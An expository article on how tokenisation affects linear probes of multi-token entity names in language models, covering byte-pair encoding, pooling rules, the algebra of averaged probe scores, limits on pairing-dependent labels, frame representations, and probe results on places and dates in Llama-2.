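# Probing multi-token entities in language models: how tokenisation affects the linear readout of concept properties

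## Why one entity has several vectors, and what a linear probe reads

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a unit from the model's fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many entities have names that take up two or more tokens, and the model computes a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token at every layer. To study what a model represents about a multi-token entity, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that takes one of these vectors and predicts a property of the entity, such as the latitude of a city or the year a painter died. Because an entity like the Eiffel Tower has no single vector, researchers must choose which one to probe, and a probe that fails at one token may succeed at another.

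### How a tokeniser splits a name

Developers normally fix the vocabulary before they train the model, often using byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words it had not seen in training.

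The algorithm starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. Each merge adds one symbol, so the size of the final vocabulary is the number of initial characters plus the number of merges. The developer has to choose only the number of merges.

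A toy example from the same paper uses a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm merges "r" with the end-of-word mark, then "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", then "e" with the word-final "r". The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but applying these merges to it in the same order gives two tokens, "low" and a word-final "er".

Pairs inside a frequent word have high counts, so merging continues until the whole word is one symbol. Pairs found only in a rare name may never become the most frequent before merging stops, so the name stays in pieces. Sennrich and colleagues also ignored pairs that cross a word boundary, so a two-word name takes at least two tokens, however famous the name is.

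The method is still widely used, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems. Llama-2, a family of models from Meta that appears in many probing experiments, has a byte-pair vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, report that it splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has anything to do with north or east. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens, "Hawai" and "i", when it is capitalised, but in lower case it becomes four, "ha", "w", "ai" and "i", so the model has twice as many vectors for the same islands. Another model may split the name differently, since vocabularies differ in size; Llama-3's is about four times as large as Llama-2's.

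### One hidden state per token per layer

Llama-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It first looks up a stored vector, the embedding, for each token, and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$. Leaving out normalisation, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe one layer as a sum:

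$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

The term $a_t^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the text. The term $m_t^{(\ell)}$ comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the existing vector, and interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream.

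Information passes between positions only through attention. In models of this type, a mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so $h_t^{(\ell)}$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$.

This matters for names because different names can begin with the same word. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which the GPT models they studied complete with "Seattle". A text that begins "The Space Station" is identical up to and including "Space", so the hidden state at "Space" is also identical in every layer. No probe could determine from that vector whether "Needle" or "Station" comes next. At best, the vector can reflect how likely the various continuations are.

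The last token is better placed than the earlier ones because, as Geva and colleagues point out, it is the only position in a name that can attend to all the name's tokens. Their example is the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Neither "Men" nor "nea" means much by itself, so the model has to combine the four pieces into a representation of one man, which researchers call detokenisation, and it can finish doing so only at "nea".

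A model does not always need the last token of a name to identify the entity. Feucht and colleagues note that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower, before it processes "el" and "Tower". How early this happens depends on how common the name is and on the context. If the preceding sentence is about sightseeing in Paris, the "E" alone may be strong evidence for the Eiffel Tower.

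The hidden state at the end of a name reflects all the text before it, and *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a vector probably contains a lot of noise from the surrounding text. The vector contains no information from the text after the name. In "Jordan scored forty points", the word that distinguishes the basketball player from the country comes after "Jordan", so it can't affect the vector there. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) addresses this by feeding the model each sentence twice and reading the vector at the name's second occurrence, where attention can reach the whole first copy.

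### What a linear probe computes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model, which take a reading and leave the model as it was. For a property with a fixed set of classes, such as the continent of a city, the probe is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

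where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Each class thus gets a score that is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. For a numerical property the softmax goes and the weighted sum is itself the prediction.

A well-known example on entity names comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran 39,585 names of places around the world through Llama-2 and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, at every layer. For a given layer the saved vectors form a matrix $A$ with one row per name. A second matrix $Y$ holds each place's latitude and longitude. They then fitted a ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

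$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$. A penalty is useful because a hidden state in Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates, depending on model size, and a regression with that many weights can fit chance patterns in the names it was trained on.

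For this reason a probe needs at least two sets of names. The weights come from the training set, which Gurnee and Tegmark also used to choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the probe on part of the training names and checking it on the rest. The score comes from a test set of names not used in fitting. For a classifier the score is usually accuracy, the share of test names it labels correctly. For a regression it is often $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. On the world map, the probe for the smallest Llama-2 reached an $R^2$ of 0.881 at 60 per cent of the model's depth.

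A property is linearly readable from a vector if a probe of this kind predicts it on held-out entities. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) expresses the probe's score as a function of the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's dataset. For a multi-token entity, the experimenter must also choose which vector the probe reads.

### The vectors to choose from

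Llama-2 splits "Eiffel Tower" into four tokens: "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Its smallest version has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the same dimensions that *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives for Llama-2's predecessor. One mention of the tower produces 4 × 32 = 128 hidden states, not counting the four input embeddings. A probe could take any one of these states, or any combination of them, as input.

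Researchers commonly train a separate probe at each layer and plot the scores. They have used several rules for the token position. Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the hidden states of a name's $n$ tokens at one layer.

- The last token, $h_n$. Gurnee and Tegmark read this one. So does *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of word identity and inflection, on the ground that earlier work had located word-level meaning in the final piece of a split word.
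- The first token, $h_1$. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) represents each span of text this way. The choice is reasonable where attention runs in both directions, as it does in the older model BERT. Where attention looks only backwards, $h_1$ contains nothing about the rest of the name except what the context already gave away.
- The mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$. This is the usual way to get a vector for a whole sentence, and *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* tests it on names as the alternative to the last token.
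- The maximum. Two different operations go by this name. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) pools over the tokens before any probe comes in, which means keeping the largest value in each coordinate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the maximum at the scoring stage, where the highest score that any token gets counts for the whole text.
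- A weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t h_t$, with weights from attention. One can train a small scoring function for the weights together with the probe, or take them from the model itself. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 such rules, includes one that weights each token by the average attention it receives at the chosen layer.
- Concatenation, $[h_1; \dots; h_n]$. Laying the vectors end to end discards nothing, but four tokens now give the probe 16,384 inputs, and a two-token name no longer fits the same probe unless one pads it.
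- A later token. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried the full stop after a news headline when predicting its date, and the score improved notably over the headline's own last token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from its full stop.

Rules can also be combined. One rule in *PoolBench* averages the vectors for the final piece of each word, so for the Eiffel Tower it would average those for "el" and "Tower". Any rule that makes one vector out of several is called pooling, and the algebra of the chosen rule limits what a linear probe can do afterwards.

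### Presence, linear readability and use

When a probe does well, saying that the model "knows" the property could amount to at least three separate claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the vector and the property are statistically related in some way, however complicated. This is nearly trivial for a whole name, because the tokens of an unambiguous name determine which place it refers to, and therefore the latitude. The four embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" together contain the latitude in the information-theoretic sense before the first layer runs, and a large enough lookup table could map them to it.

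Alain and Bengio use two versions of a photograph of a lion, one as raw computer code and one as a picture, to illustrate that containing information does not make it usable. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture helps a person decide whether to run. They also cite the data processing inequality, a theorem by which later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, yet later layers are easier to read. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe's error on validation images fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they tested.

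In a language model, the theorem applies to the vectors of all positions together, but not to the vector at a single position, because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "Tower" contains nothing about "E" at the embedding stage but may contain a good deal about it a few layers later. So when we ask whether information about a multi-token entity is present, we have to specify a position and a layer, unless we are asking about the whole name at once.

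Linear readability is the stronger claim, and a linear probe tests it directly, but only at a particular layer and for a particular token or pooling rule. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the property at all, especially for a multi-token name, because the property may be readable at a different token, one layer further up, or only by a nonlinear probe. Belinkov quotes earlier papers that made this inference. Readability can also fall with depth. Feucht and colleagues found that, over the early layers, a name's tokens become harder to recover from the hidden state at its last token, an effect they call erasure.

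A probe's score cannot show whether the property, in the form the probe found it, affects the model's later predictions, because the probe is trained separately and is not part of the model. Gurnee and Tegmark note this limitation of their own method. Testing whether the model uses the property requires intervening in its computation. Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a subject's name, then restored a single hidden state from the undisturbed run, a technique now known as activation patching. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This is good evidence that the model uses the vector, but much weaker evidence that it uses any one property, because the experiment restores everything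 in the vector at once.

Interventions aimed at a single property have given mixed results. Belinkov's review describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that had been easy to probe did not necessarily cause much damage. The review also describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust the hidden states, and their model got better at sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. A model may or may not rely on a property that a probe can read, and the probe score does not distinguish the two cases.

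## What a linear readout can and cannot do with several token vectors

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of coordinates, and most pooling rules take a weighted sum of vectors, so simple algebra is enough to predict much of what happens when researchers combine the two. Averaging the token vectors of a name can weaken or strengthen a signal, depending on how many of the tokens carry it. Linear probes cannot read some properties until the model itself has combined the tokens.

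### Averaging vectors averages scores

Take a name with $n$ tokens, whose hidden states at one layer are $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and a probe for a yes-or-no property with weights $w$ and offset $b$. The probe gives token $t$ the score $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ and answers yes if the score is above some threshold. On the mean of the hidden states, the same probe gives

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} h_t\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} (w \cdot h_t + b) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s_t$$

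Applying a linear probe to the mean of several token vectors gives the same score as probing each token and averaging the scores. The result can differ from a majority vote. If the four tokens of "Eiffel Tower" score −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 6, and the threshold is zero, three of the four tokens fall below the threshold, but the mean score of 0.375 is above it. In a probe with several classes, the equality holds for the scores before the softmax, but generally not for the probabilities after it.

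The identity also assumes a fixed $w$. In practice, researchers train a new probe on the pooled vectors, and training may find a direction in which the earlier tokens interfere less. A probe trained on means can therefore do better than the average of last-token scores would suggest.

Replacing $1/n$ in the formula with any fixed weights that add up to one gives a weighted average of the scores. In attention pooling, the weights depend on the hidden states, so the full rule is not linear, even if its last step is a linear probe. Taking the highest score among the tokens is not linear either.

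Concatenating the token vectors gives each position its own weights $u_t$, so the score is $\sum_t u_t \cdot h_t + b$. The last-token readout is the special case where $u_n = w$ and every other $u_t$ is zero, and the mean readout is the case where every $u_t$ is $w/n$. For names of a given length, the best concatenated probe is therefore at least as good as the best last-token or mean probe.

A linear probe on $n$ concatenated token vectors includes the last-token probe as a special case, so with the best possible weights it does at least as well. However, the experimenter has to learn those weights from a limited number of names. The concatenated probe has $n \times d$ weights, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in one hidden state, so with a few thousand names it may do worse than the last-token probe on held-out names.

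Padding shorter names to a fixed length with zeros on the left keeps the last token in the last slot, so the last-token readout remains a special case for names of every length. The mean readout does not remain a special case when lengths vary, because the weight in each slot is fixed. Weights of $w/4$ in each of four slots give the right average for a four-token name, but only half the right average for a two-token name.

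### When averaging dilutes a signal, and when it helps

Suppose half of a set of entities have some property, and the property adds 2 to the score of a name's last token and nothing to the scores of the other tokens. Every token's score also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

For one-token names, scores centre on 0 for entities without the property and on 2 for entities with it, so the best threshold is 1. Each centre is one standard deviation from the threshold, so the probe classifies 84.1 per cent of entities correctly.

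For four-token names, averaging the token vectors shrinks the signal from 2 to 2/4 = 0.5. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the noise falls only by half, to $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. The best threshold is 0.25, half a standard deviation from each group's mean, and accuracy falls to 69.1 per cent.

If the experimenter keeps the old threshold of 1, accuracy is only 56.8 per cent. The probe correctly classifies 97.7 per cent of the entities without the property but only 15.9 per cent of those with it. Someone who trains a probe on one-token names and applies it to the averaged vectors of longer ones could easily get this result. The model would then appear not to represent the property for longer names, although the last token carries the same signal as before and a last-token probe would still score 84.1 per cent.

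Taking the highest of the four scores does better than the mean here, reaching about 75 per cent with its best threshold. It still does worse than using the last token alone, because each extra token adds another chance that noise will produce a high score.

The reverse case is just as easy to construct. If the property adds 2 to the score of every token, the mean keeps the full signal of 2 while the noise still drops to 0.5. The threshold of 1 is now two standard deviations from each group, and accuracy rises to 97.7 per cent. More generally, if $k$ of the $n$ tokens carry the signal, the accuracy of the mean in this example is $\Phi(k/\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a four-token name:

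| Tokens that carry the signal | Signal in the mean | Accuracy of the mean | Accuracy of the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| Last two | 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Last three | 1.5 | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| All four | 2.0 | 97.7% | 84.1% |

The two rules perform equally well when $k = \sqrt{n}$. For a nine-token name, averaging does better only if more than three of the tokens contain the signal.

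The noise in real hidden states is unlikely to be independent across tokens, since the tokens of a name share a context and later ones attend to earlier ones. If the noise in any two tokens has a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the mean of four falls only to 0.79. Accuracy with the signal in all four tokens is then 89.7 per cent instead of 97.7, so averaging still helps, but by less. We can't work out from the algebra how many tokens carry a given property in a real model, so we need experiments that compare pooling rules.

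### Labels that depend on the pairing

Noise was the only obstacle in these examples. Some labels defeat a linear probe even when there is no noise at all.

Four hypothetical musicians share two first names and two surnames, each a single token. Olga Brandt and Pavel Quist are violinists, while Olga Quist and Pavel Brandt are pianists. Neither the first name nor the surname alone predicts the instrument, but the two together determine it.

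Suppose a readout gives each musician the score $f(\text{first}) + g(\text{last})$, where $f$ and $g$ can be any functions at all, and suppose the violinists score above a threshold $c$ and the pianists below it. For the violinists,

$$f(\text{Olga}) + g(\text{Brandt}) > c, \qquad f(\text{Pavel}) + g(\text{Quist}) > c$$

and for the pianists,

$$f(\text{Olga}) + g(\text{Quist}) < c, \qquad f(\text{Pavel}) + g(\text{Brandt}) < c$$

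Adding the two inequalities for the violinists gives $f(\text{Olga}) + f(\text{Pavel}) + g(\text{Brandt}) + g(\text{Quist}) > 2c$. Adding the two for the pianists gives the same sum $< 2c$. These cannot both be true, so no such readout exists.

The proof covers every linear probe on the token embeddings, because each computes a score of this form. For the mean, $f$ and $g$ are each half the probe's score for the token. For concatenation, they use different weights, but the proof still applies. Taking the higher of the two token scores also fails. If Olga Brandt is above the threshold, then "Olga" or "Brandt" must be above it alone, and that token would also put one of the pianists above it.

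The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a series of posts on how language models recall facts, gives a version with real athletes. Any linear function $f$ of the summed name tokens satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A detector that fires on both basketball players must therefore fire on at least one of the mixed names, whatever sport that person plays.

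The limit applies only when all four combinations occur and the labels cross. Even then, a linear probe on embeddings can reach 75 per cent, because a sum can fit any three of the four musicians. Most real datasets contain few complete sets of four, and a surname alone often hints at a person's country or language. A probe on raw embeddings may therefore score well above chance on real names, but this would not be evidence that the model had combined anything.

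### What has to change before a linear probe can succeed

The model has to add something to the vector that depends on both tokens at once. Many networks do this with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $x$ be 1 if the first name is Olga and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the surname is Brandt and 0 otherwise. Then

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

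is 1 for Olga Brandt and 0 for the other three musicians. Once $a$ is available as a coordinate, the weighted sum $1 - x - y + 2a$ equals 1 for both violinists and 0 for both pianists. One extra coordinate has made the instrument linearly readable.

In a transformer this takes at least two operations. Attention first has to bring information about "Olga" to the position of "Brandt". If the attention weights are fixed, this is not enough, because the vector at "Brandt" is still a sum of one term per token and the proof still applies. Real attention weights depend on the tokens, so attention can contribute some interaction itself, but most of it probably comes from the MLPs.

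The Google DeepMind team studied this in the open language model Pythia 2.8B, using 1,500 athletes in three sports whom the model classified correctly. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace the model's first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, with a modest loss of accuracy. The sport was hard to read linearly from this sum. By layer 6, after several MLPs, a linear readout derived from the model's own weights was right about 90 per cent of the time.

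The team also measured how far each stage departed from the athlete equation above. Most MLP outputs were 60 to 70 per cent of the way from a pure sum to no linear structure. The residual stream departed less, rising from about 30 per cent after layer 2 to 50 per cent after layer 6, as one would expect when each layer adds to the running total without replacing it. A linear probe can work while the old sum is still present. In the musicians example, $x$ and $y$ are still there when $a$ appears. These measurements come from one model and a simplified version of its circuit, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

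The way a researcher defines a property can create the same kind of limit. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. A piece's colour depends on the combination of two facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, just as the instrument depends on the combination of two names. If the model stores the two facts as separate terms in a sum, a linear probe can read each of them but not the colour. The low score would then result from the choice of property, even though the vector contains the state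 of the board.

### Word order

A mean of static embeddings also loses the order of the tokens, because a token's static embedding is the same in every text and addition gives the same result in any order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a sum or mean of token representations therefore assigns "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then distinguish the two names.

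Some models, including GPT-2, add a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, but the mean of the resulting vectors still doesn't depend on token order. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the position vectors, the sum for "black hole" is $e_{\text{black}} + p_1 + e_{\text{hole}} + p_2$, and the sum for "hole black" has the same four terms.

The mean of hidden states from later layers can depend on word order. Only the vector at the second word can reflect both words, and that word is "hole" in "black hole" but "black" in "hole black". The two means can therefore differ, though not necessarily in a way that a given probe can use.

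Order and pairing are separate problems. In the simplified Pythia circuit, attention puts first names and surnames in different parts of the vector, so "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname. The vector at the last token is still a sum, but it preserves order, as does concatenating the embeddings. In both cases, a linear readout cannot recover a label that depends on the pairing until a nonlinear step has combined the tokens.

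Gong and colleagues found a large difference between combined and uncombined tokens. They took 500 words that five different models each represent as a single token, and obtained one reference direction per word with J-lens, a method that estimates how a hidden state affects the model's later output. They split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and tried to identify the original word from the 500 directions. Averaging the directions for the two fragments identified the right word between 23.4 and 66.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Using only the first fragment's direction identified it at most 58.2 per cent of the time.

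Gong and colleagues' own method gave the model the two fragments in a short prompt, had it process an unrelated sentence about Paris, and took a weighted average of the hidden states at chosen positions in that sentence. This vector identified the right word 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the time. Because this method also averages, averaging alone can't explain the fragment baseline's poor results. Unlike the baseline, the method averages after the model has processed the fragments together. The test measures only recovery of a word's identity, and it doesn't compare the mean of a name's own hidden states with the last one, which is the choice most probing studies face.

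### Words as ordered sets of vectors

If a single vector loses too much information, one alternative is to keep the vectors for all the tokens. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) propose that a model represents a word of several tokens as an ordered set of vectors. This extends the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. Earlier work had mostly tested that hypothesis on single tokens.

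The vectors in question are unembeddings. A language model stores one for each token in its vocabulary and scores each candidate for the next token by the inner product of that token's unembedding with the final hidden state. For a word with tokens $1, \dots, k$, Valois and colleagues arrange the unembeddings $u_1, \dots, u_k$ as the columns of a matrix:

$$U = [\,u_1, u_2, \dots, u_k\,] \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k}$$

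In linear algebra, a $k$-frame is an ordered set of $k$ linearly independent vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The hypothesis is that words are frames. Order matters because the same tokens can form different words. For example, "ad" and "mit" form "admit" in that order and "mitad", Spanish for "half", in reverse. The two words have the same mean token vector but different matrices of token vectors.

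Valois and colleagues also define a frame correlation, which measures how similar two frames are, and a concept frame, which is an average of the frames of words that share a concept. With these, one can measure how strongly a word of several tokens expresses a concept, much as one would compare a single vector with a direction.

Valois and colleagues checked whether words are frames by computing the rank of each word's matrix, the number of linearly independent columns it has. More than 99 per cent of words had full rank, and ranks stayed close to the maximum for words of up to three or four tokens.

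This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because almost any set of vectors would pass. Four vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one, so a model with random unembeddings would give nearly the same result. The main exceptions would be words that contain the same token twice, since two identical columns can't be independent. Valois and colleagues themselves attribute the high ranks to the large number of dimensions. The test shows that the matrices satisfy the definition of a frame, which the rest of the framework requires, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the tokens as a unit or whether the frame contains the meaning of the word.

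They also measured how well words match their concept frames, but built those frames from the same words. This guarantees some match, for the same reason that a probe does well on the names it was trained on. A stricter test would leave each word out of the average before scoring it.

For probing, a frame is equivalent to a concatenation. A weighted sum of the entries of $U$ has one term for each token, so the pairing proof applies to it. Frames preserve the order of the tokens, but no linear readout of a frame could separate the violinists from the pianists. The frame for "Jordan" is the same in a text about basketball as in one about the Middle East, because unembeddings are static. One could build frames from hidden states, which reflect context, but the rank test provides no evidence about those.

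### Formal theories beyond single tokens

The single-token restriction goes back to the way early theories defined a concept. An influential account by Park and colleagues, which Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate, starts from the formula for the next token:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big)$$

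Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state after the text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding of the token $y$. A concept is a change between two possible outputs, such as from "king" to "queen". It has a linear representation $\bar{\gamma}_W$ if the difference between the unembeddings always points the same way:

$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\,\bar{\gamma}_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are the two outputs and $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair. Because $\gamma$ exists only for single tokens, both outputs have to be single tokens. One of the concepts that Park and colleagues tested was the relation between a country and its capital. If the tokeniser splits "Ouagadougou", then Burkina Faso and its capital can't serve as an example, because there is no vector $\gamma(\text{Ouagadougou})$ to subtract from.

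Park and colleagues' main result connects three ideas of linear representation: that pairs for a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. The connection relies on an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues point out that later work weakened the evidence for this perpendicularity, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. A similar objection applies to the rank test.

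Single-token pairs are a problem for other concepts too. Nguyen and Leng note that no pair of tokens represents the difference between true and false statements. Even a suitable pair can be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in card rank.

Their solution is to use pairs of prompts instead of pairs of tokens. For each pair $i$, they subtract the hidden state for a prompt without the concept from the hidden state for a prompt with it, to get a difference $\delta_i$. They assume that the directions of these differences scatter around the true concept direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a rough equivalent of the normal distribution on a sphere. The maximum likelihood estimate of the concept direction is then, in the simplest version, proportional to

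$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|}$$

Each pair contributes a vector of length one, so a pair with an unusually large difference can't dominate the result. The prompts can contain names of any length. But Nguyen and Leng assume a concept has a single direction, whereas Park and colleagues tried to derive its properties from the model's predictions. The method still doesn't specify which token in the prompt to take the hidden state from.

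*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the model's predictions. It treats the final hidden state as a function of the whole token sequence and uses unembeddings only for single tokens. A name in the input can therefore have several tokens, but the model's answer must be one token. The paper defines a property by appending a question to the text, such as "Is the text written in English?". The property is linearly readable if a linear probe on the text alone can separate the texts for which the model's most likely next token after the question is "yes" from those for which it is "no".

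One could apply this to entities by following "Eiffel Tower" with the question "Is it in France?" The labels would be the model's own answers, whether or not they are correct, so the probe would test whether the model's answer is already readable at the end of the name, before the model reads the question.

Different models can produce identical next-token probabilities from different internal vectors, and Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties such models must share. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. This is because the parts of the final hidden state that affect the predictions are the same in all these models up to an invertible linear map, so a linear probe on those parts in one model can be converted into a linear probe for another. The remaining parts of the vector can differ freely, so a probe that uses them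 may find a property in one model that is missing from another with the same predictions.

These theorems about unembeddings and predictions apply only to the final layer, but most probes on names read from middle layers. Lee and colleagues note that experiments consistently find the clearest linear structure in those middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why. So a researcher who trains a linear probe at layer 16 of 32 can't cite the theorems as a reason to expect it to work.

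Lee and colleagues' own definition avoids the restriction to single tokens and the restriction to the last layer by claiming less. It fixes a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, and a feature with correct values $y_f(x)$, a measure of error $\ell_f$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented at that location if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

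$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

This formalises what a held-out probe score estimates. It allows a name to have any number of tokens but requires one vector $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ for each input. Under this definition, a probe for longitude at "Tower" and a probe on the mean of all four tokens in the same layer test different hypotheses, and one can be true while the other is false.

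## Probes for an entity's properties at the last token of its name

Most evidence about real names comes from probes that read the last token. These probes can recover the coordinates of places, the death years of historical figures and the sports of athletes, usually best from the middle layers onwards. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the Pythia tokeniser splits the names of 97 per cent of the places and historical figures in a widely used collection into several tokens, with a median of three tokens per name. So linear probes can work on multi-token entities. It is much less clear whether they work worse as names get longer, because long names also differ from short ones in other ways.

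### Places and dates in Llama-2

The collection comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who built six datasets of names. They trained linear probes on the last token of each name and also tried a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out names at 60 per cent of each model's depth.

| Dataset | Names | Example | Property | Linear, 7B model | Linear, 70B model | Nonlinear, 70B model |
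|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | "Caspian Sea" | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | "Fenway Park" | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York places | 19,838 | "Borden Avenue Bridge" | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | "Dante Alighieri" | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | "Stephen King's It" | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
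| News headlines | 28,389 | A full headline | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Most of the names refer to well-known entities. The world places each had at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, and the historical figures were roughly the 350 most famous people to die in each decade.

About a quarter of the world places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data came with a state or province at the end, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A last-token probe would have read the vector at "Iowa", whose embedding alone indicates roughly where the county is. They therefore rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe reads the vector at "County". Attention can still bring information from "Iowa" to that position, so the probe may be recovering the state's location rather than the county's.

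They trained a probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models. The scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a name. But a model might also need several layers to retrieve facts about an entity with a one-token name, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

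Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2's training data had about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia's.

New York was the hardest dataset, as expected given that most of its places are obscure. Obscurity is a plausible explanation, but the names themselves could also explain the low score, since a name like "Borden Avenue Bridge" is long and ends in a generic word. We can't tell from the score alone which of these matters, or whether the model doesn't represent the locations at all.

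The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02, and on headlines in the 7B model it was almost 0.1 worse. If the last-token vector still held the tokens of a name as a plain sum, a nonlinear probe might have found locations that a linear one could not. The small gains suggest that by this depth the model has already combined the name's tokens in most of the ways that are useful.

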